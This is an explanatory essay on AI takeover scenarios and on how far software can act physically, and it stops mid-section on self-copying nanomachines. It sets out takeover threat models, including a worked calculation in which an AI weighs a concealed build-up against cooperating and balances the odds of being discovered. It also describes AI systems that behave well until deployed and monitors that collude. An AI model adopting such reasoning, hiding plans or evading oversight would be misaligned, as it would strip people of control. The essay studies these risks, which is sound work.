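# How far an AI can act on the physical world, and what this means for takeover scenarios

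## How a system without a body affects the physical world

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems gain control that people cannot reverse, whether or not anyone dies. Researchers have argued about the possibility for at least twenty years, often focusing on how capable AI systems will become and whether they will pursue the goals their developers intended. The possibility also depends on how AI systems can affect the physical world. An AI system is software running on computers, and it changes the world outside them only when a motor, a hired worker, a microbe or something else carries out its decisions. How large, fast and widespread those changes can be affects whether people should expect a strike everywhere at once, a slow build-up of machines, or control gained through people who do the physical work.

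In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes a "powerful AI" that exists only on computers, is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most fields, and runs as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It can order materials, give directions to people, and operate robots or laboratory equipment through a computer. Amodei adds that the response time of the physical world may limit it, though writers on the subject disagree about how much.

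### Reach, takeover and extinction

*Physical reach* is the set of physical changes an agent can bring about within a given time, by any means it controls or can enlist. The definition includes time because a change that is out of reach this week may be within reach in ten years. A *bounded-power agent* has limited energy, force and machinery, however well it reasons. Every person, company and army is one. An *actuator* is any device that turns a signal into force or motion, such as a motor, a valve or a robot arm.

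An AI takeover would not necessarily cause human extinction. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* uses "defeat" for any outcome in which AI systems have killed, enslaved or forcibly contained everyone. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* defines takeover more separately from its death toll, as AI systems seizing effectively all power against their developers' intentions, other than through deals with people that the AI side largely honours. It defines extinction as the death of every human within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. If a takeover happens, it puts the chance of extinction at 25% and expects about half of the people then living to die. These are rough guesses, from what the author calls low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. One reason given is that a weaker AI might kill a larger share of people, because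 it would have more trouble securing a takeover while leaving them alive.

Extinction is harder to argue for than takeover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people live in many places and circumstances, and that some would adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. Permanent disempowerment needs no such disaster. It could happen gradually, amid material prosperity, as people hand over decisions and lose any realistic way of taking them back. An AI system that killed everyone would also need *self-sufficiency*, the ability to keep its power, chips and machines running without human labour, while one that ruled over people could have them do this work.

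"Loss of control" is a looser term than either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it, which would not be a takeover. The International AI Safety Report describes AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) observes that those words, read literally, also cover a world where nobody is left to regain control.

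### Signals travel, force has to be there

No two points on the Earth's surface are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, and a signal in optical fibre covers that distance in about a tenth of a second. An AI system with a network connection can therefore send an instruction to almost any connected device on the planet in less time than a person needs to react to a noise.

An AI can send instructions over long distances, but it can move something only if an actuator is at the spot, with energy to drive it and material to work on. Lifting a tonne by one metre takes about 9,800 joules, so a motor that delivers one kilowatt needs about ten seconds, whoever controls it. A more capable controller may find a better use for the motor or a way to avoid the lift, but it cannot make the same motor do the same lift in one second. If there is no motor at the spot, someone has to bring one, and ships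 take weeks to cross an ocean. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists limits on both communication and physical work that would still apply to AI far beyond human ability: nothing carries information faster than light, and building things takes time, energy and other physical resources.

A large data centre can use as much power as millions of labourers, but it uses that power to process signals rather than to exert force. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks xAI's Colossus 2 second, with about 946 megawatts of capacity for its computing hardware. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. If the 946 megawatts drove electric motors at 80% efficiency, the motors would deliver 757 megawatts of mechanical power. A labourer can sustain about 75 watts through a working day, so the motors would match about 10 million labourers working at once, or 30 million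 working eight-hour shifts if the motors ran day and night. This estimate is rough because the site may draw less than its capacity, and Epoch AI expects its capacity figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. That margin gives a range of about 7 to 14 million labourers working at once.

Colossus 2 has no such motors. Nearly all the electricity that goes into its chips becomes heat, and the useful output is signals. As built, the site is less able to move a pile of bricks next door than one person with a wheelbarrow. The effect of its signals depends on who or what receives them.

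### Four channels from signal to force

An AI system can act through the machines people connect it to, which they do because it is profitable. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) lists factories, laboratories, weapons, drones, vehicles and electrical grids, and notes that much more of the world's infrastructure may be automated by the time the AI systems he worries about exist. How much an AI can do this way depends on how many machines are connected and what each can lift, cut or carry, and there are still few robots compared with human workers. The AI can act only as fast as the equipment allows. A valve closes in seconds, while a furnace may take hours to heat. It can also act only where the machines are, or as far as they can travel before their batteries run out. Most machines do only one job, so Carlsmith singles out general-purpose robots and flexible automated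 manufacturing, which an AI could use to build other things. Owners can disconnect the machines if they notice a reason to. According to Cold Takes, they will probably do the opposite for a long time, handing over cars, robots and military drones as AI proves profitable.

An AI can also take control of equipment without the owner's consent by breaking into computers. It could target *operational technology*, the computers that run physical equipment such as power grids, water works and factories. It could also target vehicles and robots that take instructions over a network, such as the self-driving cars Amodei mentions. It could not operate a valve that has to be turned by hand. Many sites run the same software, so one flaw may give access to equipment in several countries. Breaking in takes time, but after that an intruder can send commands at network speed. Carlsmith stresses that hacking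 skill has to be judged against the defences of its time, which may also use AI. The intruder keeps control until somebody notices and cuts the connection or the power. Seizing a machine also gives it no new abilities, so a hijacked car can block a road or hit something but cannot repair a transformer.

*People it pays or persuades.* This channel has the widest range, since people live almost everywhere and already have hands, vehicles, tools and keys. Carlsmith names payment, promises, persuasion and coercion as ways to obtain their labour. Amodei doubts that an AI would need a physical presence at all, given how much people already do for someone they have never met. Money and people's willingness limit the size of the channel. Paying a million people $100 a day would cost $100 million a day, and how much money an AI system could get would depend, according to Carlsmith, on its starting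 position, abilities and competition. People also work at human speed and need time to travel, train and sleep. Each recruit makes secrecy harder, because any of them may reveal what they have seen. Even so, a small number of recruits might accomplish a lot. Karnofsky imagines human allies who rent servers and buy property in their own names, so that a headquarters for AI systems looks to the authorities like ordinary human property.

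*Things that copy themselves.* An organism or machine that makes more of itself escapes the limits of whatever made the first one. If a stock starts at *N*₀ and its *doubling time* (the time it takes to double) is *T*, then after a time *t* it has grown to

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*).

Thirty doublings turn one copy into about a billion, which takes a month if the doubling time is one day and thirty years if it is one year. The doubling time therefore matters much more than the size of the first batch. Growth slows when material, energy or hosts run short, or when people manage to curb it. A pathogen takes its energy and material from the bodies it infects, and travels as far as they do. Carlsmith contrasts a collapsed bridge, whose damage stays in one place, with an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory and becomes harder to contain as it spreads.

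Machines that copy themselves are further off. No factory today builds another complete factory from raw materials. Robots and factories together might one day do so, and the rapid growth of physical production that followed would be an *industrial explosion*. *Molecular nanotechnology*, a proposal for machines that would place molecules one at a time, would apply the idea of self-copying at a microscopic scale. In each case, a person or a laboratory robot must make the first copy, probably after failed attempts. Carlsmith notes that some kinds of science need laboratories, workers and physical experiments.

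An AI can also use one channel to gain access to another. Money earned online can hire people, who can buy machines, which can help make more machines. The speed of a plan that used all four would be limited by the slowest step it could not skip or run in parallel.

### Releasing energy that others have stored

An agent with little force of its own can still have large effects, because a short command can release energy that somebody else collected and stored.

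On 7 April 2025 hackers took control of a dam at Bremanger in western Norway and opened a flood gate. Water ran out at 500 litres a second for four hours before anyone detected and stopped the attack, as ArcticToday reported in *Norway spy chief blames Russian hackers for dam sabotage in April*. The mechanics would be the same for an AI system. The 7,200 tonnes of water released gave up about 20 kilowatt-hours for every metre they fell, which is what 33 labourers working at 75 watts each produce in an eight-hour day. Rain and gravity supplied that energy, and the message that opened the gate needed almost none.

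When an agent acts by releasing stored energy, its effects depend on how much energy others have stored, how much of it one command can release at once, and what lies in the way, rather than on its own strength. When attackers opened a valve at a Norwegian dam, the extra flow reached 497 litres a second over the required minimum, in a riverbed that officials said could have handled 20,000, according to WaterISAC's *Threat Actors’ Breach of Norwegian Dam Cause Valve to Open* (2025). The river rose slightly and nobody was injured. Fuel depots, chemical plants and loaded weapons hold far more dangerous stores, and an order that soldiers obey works in much the same way as a valve. Limiting the force that an AI system can itself exert therefore doesn't limit its effects, unless the stores within its reach are small or well guarded.

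### Two opposed assumptions

The assumption of *local action* is that an agent changes only what its actuators touch, and that the effects spread from there no faster than the physical processes that carry them. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, examines what follows from this assumption. The location of an agent's sensors and actuators marks the boundary between the agent and everything else. An agent spread over a continent has to wait for messages to travel between its parts, which limits how quickly it can respond as a whole. It can place copies of itself near the action beforehand, but copies that have to agree are limited by a known result in distributed computing that, in general, no network can guarantee consistent information, constant availability and tolerance of broken links all at once. Improving the hardware takes physical time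 too, because new devices need experiments, which can run no faster than the process being studied. Many prediction problems also become harder so quickly as variables are added that the benefit of extra computing power grows only logarithmically. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) likewise argues that additional reasoning brings diminishing returns in open-ended, real-world settings, where gathering meaningful data takes physical effort as well as computation.

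*Instant global optimisation* is the assumption that a sufficiently intelligent agent can rearrange the whole world almost as soon as it decides to. Amodei's earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace* rejects it as one of two extreme positions. According to that position, superior intelligence builds on itself, solves every scientific, engineering and operational task almost immediately, and transforms the world within seconds or days. Milder versions may say only that the change happens "quickly". In a passage of *Superintelligence* quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reasons that humans consist of useful resources, such as conveniently located atoms, and depend on many more, so humanity could easily become extinct quickly. On this view, invention lets an AI carry out its decisions so fast. Bostrom's AI, as Cold Takes summarises it,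 has "cognitive superpowers": it improves itself, breaks into software across the world, grows rich, and develops weapons that are quick and cheap to build and strong enough to overpower armies. It would then hold a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that it could defeat all opposition combined. Takahashi defines the term more strictly, as having an effective countermeasure to every possible move by the opponents. One version of the view does not require fast construction, because an agent could put its means in place quietly over months or years and then use them everywhere in the same minute.

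### What each kind of evidence can show

Any full account of a takeover has many steps, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn that support for one step does not automatically carry over to the rest. Arguments about incentives address whether an AI system would try to take over, not whether it could. Physical calculations can show that something is impossible, or that no known law forbids it, but not whether it will exist this century. Economic models derive growth rates from assumptions about costs and doubling times, so a wrong assumption produces a wrong growth rate. Scenario studies trace the steps in sequence to find the one that fails, which makes them better for finding weak points than for estimating probabilities. Experiments are the most direct test of what an AI system can do with real equipment, but they cover only the systems and tasks that somebody has tried, and most of those systems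 are out of date within a year. The record of machines in service and past attacks provides the firmest facts, such as how many robots exist and what hackers have managed to break, but it includes no takeover attempt by a system more capable than the people defending against it.

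## How assumptions about reach change the threat

An agent that could rearrange the whole world in an afternoon would have no reason to bargain with anyone. It would need to hide only until it was ready, and if it had judged its abilities correctly, it would run little risk of failing. Eliezer Yudkowsky's scenario, in which molecular machines kill everyone at the same moment, assumes an agent close to this. An agent with bounded power would have to gather machines, money or helpers in stages, and at any stage somebody might notice or a helper might change sides. It may do better to keep doing the work people give it. Assumptions about an AI's reach therefore affect predictions of whether it would attempt a takeover, as well as whether the attempt would work.

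### What an AI would have to weigh

Carlsmith admits that his 2021 report on power-seeking AI said too little about this choice. In a later essay, he sets out three kinds of condition that an AI must meet before it seeks power in the way people worry about. It must act on plans and be able to recognise a plan for gaining power. It must care about outcomes far enough in the future that it has time to gain power and use it. And it must judge that seeking power is better overall than its best alternative.

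An AI's reach affects how far into the future it must care about to have a reason to take over. If an AI has ten minutes to finish a coding task, breaking into other computers for extra processing power may take too long, even if it would help. Under instant global optimisation, ten minutes might be enough, and an AI with almost any goal could find a use for taking over. If a takeover needs five years of preparation, only an AI that cares about what happens more than five years from now has a reason to start. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for building AI systems that care about the unlimited future. But he thinks some of the work people want done, such as helping a company grow over five years, needs a fairly long view, and that a system might acquire a longer one than its designers intended.

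To compare the attempt with the alternative, he uses the case of an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She would have an even chance of getting $10 million, and would then have to live on the run. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she minds lying and stealing, how much she dreads being caught, and how content she is with her job. An AI considering a takeover has to weigh the same four things.

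According to Carlsmith, much of the classic writing on AI risk avoids this comparison by assuming a decisive strategic advantage. If an AI can take over very easily and in many different ways, it can ignore the consequences of failure. Its objections to particular methods also matter less, because it can probably find a method it doesn't object to. Even a slight preference for controlling the world would then be enough to motivate a takeover. He notes that ease and variety are separate assumptions. An AI with one highly reliable route to power might still refuse to take it if that route involved killing people and the AI was unwilling to kill.

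### One dominant system or many limited ones

Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent AI would have a decisive strategic advantage if AI abilities rose very fast. He doesn't think it's obvious, because somewhat weaker AI systems would already exist and would have changed the world by then. Some of them would be strengthening computer security and monitoring the new system, and rival developers would have systems not far behind.

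But all these protections consist of powerful AI systems, so he also defines a wider class of situations, called *global vulnerability conditions*. People are in one when they keep their power only because they succeed in restricting what AI systems can do, or because AI systems with a real chance of seizing power choose not to. The extreme case is a single system with a decisive strategic advantage. In other cases, several systems act together, as when an AI used to monitor another approves behaviour that it recognises as dangerous. Systems can also act separately, as when one company's AI stops obeying, people turn to a second company's AI for help, and then that one stops obeying too.

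Takeover scenarios with many AI systems need more explanation than scenarios with one. If the systems cooperate, the explanation has to cover how they do so and why each prefers a deal with the others to a deal with people. If they act separately, it has to cover why they all act within the same period, since a long gap would give people time to respond to one before the next begins. Carlsmith nevertheless expects the default path to superintelligent AI to lead to some kind of global vulnerability, and he thinks this vulnerability will be much harder to avoid than a single dominant system.

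Even if each AI system has limited physical reach, many systems together can have far more. An AI that runs the cranes in one port can stop work at that port. If copies of it run the cranes in most ports, and similar systems dispatch the lorries, together they can stop most of a country's trade without any of them gaining a new ability. Copies of one model are also likely to share any faults from training, so a fault that leads one copy to stop obeying may well appear in the others.

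### A worked example: attempt or cooperate

The numbers in this example are an illustration and do not describe any real system. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0 and continued cooperation with people at 0.3. If its chance of success is *P*, an attempt is worth *P* to it on average, so the attempt pays only if *P* exceeds 0.3. For any other values *S* of success, *F* of failure and *C* of cooperation, the attempt pays if

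*P* > (*C* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*).

With near-unlimited reach, *P* is close to 1, and the AI makes the attempt. With limited reach, it must first get through a build-up. If people have a 5% chance of discovering the build-up each month, and discovery always ends it, the chance of getting through *n* months is 0.95^*n*, which is 0.74 for six months and 0.29 for 24. Even if success is certain once the build-up is complete, the six-month plan is worth attempting for the AI and the 24-month plan is not. The longest build-up worth attempting is 23 months, or nine months if the final move works only half the time.

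Changing one assumption at a time moves the limit a long way:

| Change to the example | Chance of success needed | Longest build-up that pays |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.30 | 23 months |
| Cooperation is worth 0.5 | 0.50 | 13 months |
| The AI must give half the gains to a partner | 0.60 | 9 months |
| Failure is worth −1 | 0.65 | 8 months |
| Monthly risk starts at 5% and rises by one point each month | 0.30 | 11 months |
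| Only half of discoveries lead to an effective response | 0.30 | 47 months |

An agent with limited reach often needs a partner, but Carlsmith points out that deals between AI systems with different values will often reduce what each can expect to gain. A monthly risk that grows is more realistic than a constant one, since a larger build-up involves more machines, payments and people. Developers can make cooperation with humans more attractive, or make a takeover attempt slower and less likely to work, and either may be enough even if the other is imperfect. Carlsmith observes that societies treat crime in much the same way, by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it is wrong.

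The example's result depends heavily on the assumption that discovery ends the attempt. People who find something odd may take it for a software fault, or disagree about what it means. The company that runs the system may be reluctant to act because it has contracts to fulfil and a rival close behind. If only half of discoveries lead to an effective response, the 24-month plan's probability of success rises from 0.29 to 0.54, and the plan becomes worth trying. Detecting a build-up therefore protects people only if someone has the authority to act and is willing to accept the consequences.

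It also assumes that the AI has to hide throughout. But people may willingly and openly install much of the equipment it would need, because that equipment makes money. If 20 of the 24 months consist of ordinary commercial deployment and only the last four need concealment, the AI's chance of avoiding detection is 0.81. During the 20 months, it has to hide only what it intends to do later. However, the owners can use that time to install locks, manual overrides and separate controls, and the AI gains from the machines only if it can control them when the owners object.

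An AI's chance of finishing its plan also improves the longer it goes undiscovered. After 18 months of a 24-month plan, that chance has risen from 0.29 to 0.74. The risk of discovery therefore discourages an AI from starting a plan much more than from finishing one that is nearly done.

An AI might not make this sort of calculation at all. Amodei thinks theorists have wrongly assumed that AI models pursue a single narrow goal in a clean, calculating way. His company's researchers find them psychologically more complicated, with a range of humanlike motives and personalities picked up in training. He takes this as a reason to doubt that AI systems will inevitably seek power, but it also means poor odds may not always deter them. In one of his examples, an AI concludes that it is playing a video game and that it wins by defeating all the other players. Limited reach would reduce the damage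 such a system could do, but it would not make the system less likely to try.

### The objection that AI has no body

In January 2026, Amodei compared powerful AI to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" with perhaps 50 million inhabitants. He thinks it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. The best counterargument he can think of is that the geniuses would have no bodies.

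He replies in a few sentences that he doubts control requires a physical presence, and that the AI systems could seize existing robots, speed up robotics research or build a fleet of robots themselves. In a footnote, he adds that they could manipulate or pay large numbers of people. He offers no further argument before turning to whether the systems would choose to take over.

This refutes the claim that software can do nothing physical, but it falls well short of showing that the geniuses could take over, because Amodei doesn't say how much of each item on the list they could get or how long it would take. A seized fleet of self-driving cars could still do only what cars do. Better robotics research would produce better designs, but somebody would still have to test them, supply the parts and manufacture the robots in large numbers. Unless people wanted the robots for their own reasons,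 the factory would have to stay hidden for the months or years the work took, which would be hard. In the worked example's terms, Amodei has shown that *P* is above zero, but the argument needs it to be above some threshold.

Hired people are the strongest item on the list. But most work for distant strangers is done within a system of employers, banks and courts, which makes the pay reliable and lets the worker assume that the job is lawful. A courier's willingness to deliver a parcel for someone he has never met does not show that he would fight his own government for them. That kind of loyalty is harder to obtain than the changes of opinion that persuasion experiments measure. A takeover through people would need it from somebody, unless the people involved never understood what they were helping with. Historically, though, some small groups of newcomers have got large numbers of strangers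 to fight beside them.

### Conquest by small forces

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) uses the three men's conquests to argue that an AI could take over without starting from overwhelming strength. He was answering people who thought it would need godlike technology, or more power than the rest of the world combined. He says that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI, though he finds them suggestive.

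Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, to conquer an Aztec empire of several million people. By the final assault on its capital, Tenochtitlan, in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, took the emperor hostage at a meeting, and ruled through him and later through puppets. Between 1506 and 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque carried out a Portuguese plan to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

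Kokotajlo doubts that weapons alone explain the victories of Cortés and Afonso. He asks whether 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. Afonso's enemies sometimes had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo credits better technology and skill in strategy and diplomacy, which he attributes to the Europeans' experience of earlier conquests. An AI might likewise succeed with better software for drones, missile defence, hacking and propaganda. He suggests picturing a war between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers. In his scenario, that side wins, and by the end the advisers are giving the orders, with loyal humans to put down rebellions.

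In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a matter of getting people to obey. The conqueror beats one rival, gains allies from the victory and uses them against the next. He also offers people a better "Schelling point" than his rivals do, meaning an option each person picks because they expect everyone else to pick it. A commenter on the talk compared the process to an epidemic. Once a conqueror's advantage passes some threshold, the size of the conquest depends more on how many people there are to conquer than on how large the advantage was. Reach gained this way compounds, as a stock of self-copying machines does.

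Readers objected that disease explained much of the conquerors' success. Smallpox killed people on both sides in Mexico, and in Peru Pizarro arrived during a civil war and a devastating plague. If epidemics explain the conquests, the lesson for AI concerns engineered pathogens and has little to do with cunning. Kokotajlo at first accepted part of this, adding that his claim held "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. His own account supports him, since Afonso had no help from plague and Cortés had taken the Aztec emperor hostage before smallpox spread. The death toll alone doesn't explain the conquests either, because even if nine people in ten had died in an empire of several million, hundreds of thousands would have remained to face 500 Spaniards. The objection is stronger if an epidemic also kills leaders and breaks the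 chain of command, because the survivors then cannot use their numbers.

Many historians object to asking how a small group of Spaniards defeated huge empires. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight recent books and finds that scholars spent much of five centuries on this misleading question. These books describe alliances that various groups joined for their own reasons, and they give less weight to technology and disease. Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, denies that small numbers of Spaniards brought down great empires with stunning speed. The Spaniards' allies vastly outnumbered them, and according to Publishers Weekly's review of the book, Restall describes the conquest as in many respects a civil war.

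The archaeologist David Carballo gives the clearest case in *Native conquistadors* (2021). The people of Tlaxcala had resisted the Aztecs for decades before the Spaniards came. They fought the Spaniards at first, then joined them, bringing tens of thousands of experienced warriors, local knowledge, food and a safe place to retreat to. Carballo writes that the conquest would have been impossible without such help. The allies expected the sort of empire they knew, which taxed its subjects but largely left them to govern themselves, whereas Spain was beginning to impose direct control. Tlaxcala kept partial self-government for the rest of the century, though Kokotajlo stresses that the Spaniards broke treaties.

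Afonso's case also has weaknesses. Sharman (2019) argues in *Empires of the weak* that Europeans had no general military superiority between the late fifteenth and late eighteenth centuries. They deferred to strong Asian and African states, and they dominated the seas largely because rulers whose power lay on land cared little about fighting there. On this view, Afonso took what the region's great powers were willing to leave undefended, so his success is weak evidence of how an AI would fare against states that were trying to stop it.

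The choice of cases is also a problem. Nobody in this debate has counted the attempts, so we can't estimate from the three successes how often a small force wins. When someone at the talk asked about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo guessed that six to a dozen parties had wandered the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. Cortés and Pizarro nearly met the same end. The successes were not all quick either, since by Kokotajlo's own dates Spain did not complete its control of the Inca lands until 1572.

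The historians' objections weaken the claim that a small force can conquer a large one by its own strength, but not the claim that a newcomer can win by joining an existing fight, which they may even strengthen. An AI would have an ally like Tlaxcala only if some country, company or faction wanted its help against a rival and believed it could control the AI afterwards. Such allies are easy to imagine, since governments and firms already want AI for these purposes. The comparison is weaker after the victory. The Spaniards could eat local food and live in the cities they had taken, and more of them kept arriving from Spain. An AI that had won a war through its human allies would still need people until it became self-sufficient.

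### Losing control without a fight

When asked at his talk which technologies would help someone conquer the world, Kokotajlo said that an AI takeover would realistically be mostly non-military. Several writers have described how people might lose control without an attack, or with one that comes only after the important changes have happened.

The best-known account is Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubts the usual picture of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage, and he describes two other ways for things to go wrong. One arises because it is easier to train AI systems to pursue what people can measure than what they actually want. A police force can use AI to lower the number of reported crimes without preventing crime, and a company can use it to raise profits without benefiting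 its customers. For a time people grow richer and most of the measures improve. Meanwhile they find it harder to understand what the systems are doing or to get anything changed, and eventually they have little say in where society is going, even if none of the systems seeks power.

In Christiano's other account, training happens to produce some systems that seek influence. They behave well because good behaviour gets them deployed more widely. Then a war, natural disaster or large cyberattack prompts some of them to stop cooperating, and each failure makes others more likely. People cannot recover because too much of what they depend on runs on the same kind of system. The breakdown is sudden, but it involves machines that people installed themselves over many years. This account resembles Carlsmith's case of systems that go rogue independently, but here a shock explains why they do so at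 about the same time.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues extend the slower account by arguing that governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on them. A state that relies on its citizens for taxes, work and soldiers has reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. If AI systems do the work and AI companies pay most of the taxes, the state loses much of that reason, even if nobody intends the change and every AI does what its owner asks.

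The worked example does not apply to the slower accounts until the late breakdown in Christiano's second account, when a shock has made resistance harder. Those accounts involve no secret build-up to discover, and people could read about each step in the business news. Physical limits change the timetable. If robots spread slowly, people stay important for longer, but the same competition still pushes firms and states to replace them.

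The slow pace is also the main reason to doubt that the process would end in permanent loss. People would have years or decades to notice what was happening, and they have often changed laws and institutions over such periods. The reply is that reversing course puts whoever goes first at a disadvantage. A company that takes decisions back from its AI systems may lose to one that doesn't, and a government may fear the same of a rival state. Christiano's account and the later one both rest on arguments about incentives, with little measurement to support them, and neither identifies a point at which the loss becomes irreversible.

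Physical work matters for a different reason in a gradual takeover than in a sudden attack. As long as power stations, mines and chip factories need human workers, people can threaten to strike, and an AI system, or a government that depends on one, has to take that threat seriously. The threat weakens with each job that a machine can do, and it disappears once machines can keep themselves running.

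## What physics allows: calculations and laboratory work on molecular machines

In the last section's worked example, an AI system had reason to risk a six-month build-up but not a 24-month one. If it could finish the build-up in a day, people would have almost no time to discover it. The laws of physics set some minimum time, but many familiar delays come from how people work now, and a more capable agent might avoid them.

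### Laws of nature and habits of engineering

*From AGI to ASI*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, sorts the limits on any superintelligent system into fundamental physics, real time, physical manipulation, imperfect observation, computational complexity and logic. Some of these limits matter little for now. Landauer's principle, for example, puts the minimum energy for erasing one bit of information at about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A computer working at that minimum on the 946 megawatts of Colossus 2 could erase about 3 × 10²⁹ bits a second. Present machines are so far from this that the principle does not constrain data centre design today.

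Real time is a more immediate limit, because experiments run no faster than what they study. Simulations can replace some experiments, but nobody can yet simulate weather, organisms or economies precisely enough. If a design needs 12 week-long rounds of testing, and each depends on the result of the one before, the work takes 12 weeks however many laboratories share it. A better theorist might need only four rounds, and more laboratories could try more variants in each. Shortening each round is much harder if cells have to grow or a reaction has to finish.

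The limits on physical manipulation also come partly from physical law and partly from habit. Nobody can build an object without the atoms it contains. Almost all the energy wasted in building it becomes heat, which has to go somewhere, but the amount wasted depends on the design of the process.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei applies economic reasoning to the same question. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and he similarly expects factors other than intelligence to limit very capable AI. He names five: the speed of the outside world, lack of data, the unpredictability of complex systems, human constraints, and physical laws. He writes that particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, so greater intelligence might mostly help by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

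Chaos can strictly limit prediction. If small errors in a forecast double every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days. Limits from computational complexity are looser, because the theorems often concern the worst case and an approximate answer is often good enough. Chemists rely on approximations because they can't solve the quantum equations exactly for large molecules. Even then, a high-quality calculation can occupy a supercomputer for days or weeks. An AI could wait that long, but someone would then have to check the approximation with an experiment.

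People impose limits such as permits, budgets, clinical trials and working hours. Amodei expects an AI that shares human values to respect the rules that protect people. A hostile AI would not have those values to restrain it, although breaking the rules might draw attention. He also thinks intelligent agents can gradually find ways around many limits that look fixed at first. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes, a delay that physics did not require. Amodei, who has worked as a biologist, believes that many more talented researchers could make discoveries of this kind at least ten times faster, though this is an informed guess.

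Lists like these rarely settle what a superintelligence could do in a particular case. *From AGI to ASI* notes that the limits it lists don't easily show whether such a system could cure ageing or restore the climate of 1750. They also don't easily show whether it could reshape matter with tiny robots, which the paper says superintelligence would not guarantee. Finding out what the limits rule out requires applying them to a specific proposal.

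### Yudkowsky's lower bound

The most demanding proposal comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for more than twenty years that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone. His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* describes an AI that orders proteins from commercial laboratories by email and persuades somebody to mix them. The proteins assemble into simple machines, which build tougher ones out of diamond-like material. The final products, which Yudkowsky calls "diamondoid bacteria", copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread around the world unnoticed, and kill everyone at the same moment.

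If this worked, it would remove nearly every limit on the AI's physical reach at once. The AI would need only a few helpers, who would not know what they were helping with. The machines would double in number quickly and be everywhere before they acted. The AI would also be able to make whatever it needed afterwards, so it would be self-sufficient.

Yudkowsky offers this scenario as a lower bound rather than a prediction. He thinks a superintelligence could do at least this much and would probably find something better. He chose molecular machines because he thinks earlier technical analysis had already shown that they are physically possible. But the scenario is a lower bound only if it would work, and for that the machines have to be possible, proteins have to be able to build them, and the AI has to get the designs right with few failed experiments and finish before anyone notices.

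### Drexler's proposal and Smalley's fingers

The engineer Eric Drexler did most of the earlier analysis. He popularised molecular nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out designs in *Nanosystems* (1992). Chemists normally make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random. Drexler proposed holding a reactive fragment on the end of a rigid tool and pressing it against the exact spot where it should bond, a method called *mechanosynthesis*. A machine that repeated this step millions of times could, in principle, build almost any stiff structure, including the parts of another such machine.

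The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes the product that Drexler's followers wanted, a desktop factory supplied with electricity, cooling, and natural gas or a similar simple fuel. It would be much easier to control than the free-living machines in Yudkowsky's scenario, which have to find their own materials and energy, move about, and survive weather. Even if someone built a working nanofactory, much of the technology in his scenario would therefore still have to be invented.

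Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought even the factory was impossible. According to *Mechanosynthesis*, a 2026 article in a newsletter about cryonics (the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival), he had two main objections. The first was that the machine's "fingers" would be too fat, because controlling a reaction means controlling many atoms at once and there isn't room for that many tools. The second was that they would be too sticky, because a tool that bonds to a fragment well enough to carry it may not let go. Smalley accepted that living cells do precise chemistry with enzymes in water, but he doubted that dry machines could match them.

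Drexler replied that he had never proposed a separate finger for each atom. His tools would carry a group of atoms already bonded together, and the tool's shape and motion would make the intended reaction more likely than competing ones. The two men published their exchange in 2003 without reaching agreement. In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council found no experimental results that would let anyone reliably predict how fast or accurate such manufacturing could be, and it recommended doing the experiments, according to the Nanofactory Collaboration, which quotes the committee's review.

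### Heat as a speed limit

Robert Freitas has spent much of his career trying to develop this technology. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), he assumed it was feasible and calculated how fast self-copying machines could convert all living things into more machines, an outcome widely known as "grey goo". The smallest suitable machine he could imagine had about 70 million atoms. Drexler had designed a mechanical arm that would place about a million molecular fragments a second, so Freitas estimated a copying time of about 100 seconds. If nothing slowed them, the descendants of one machine would use up the carbon in all living things in 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours.

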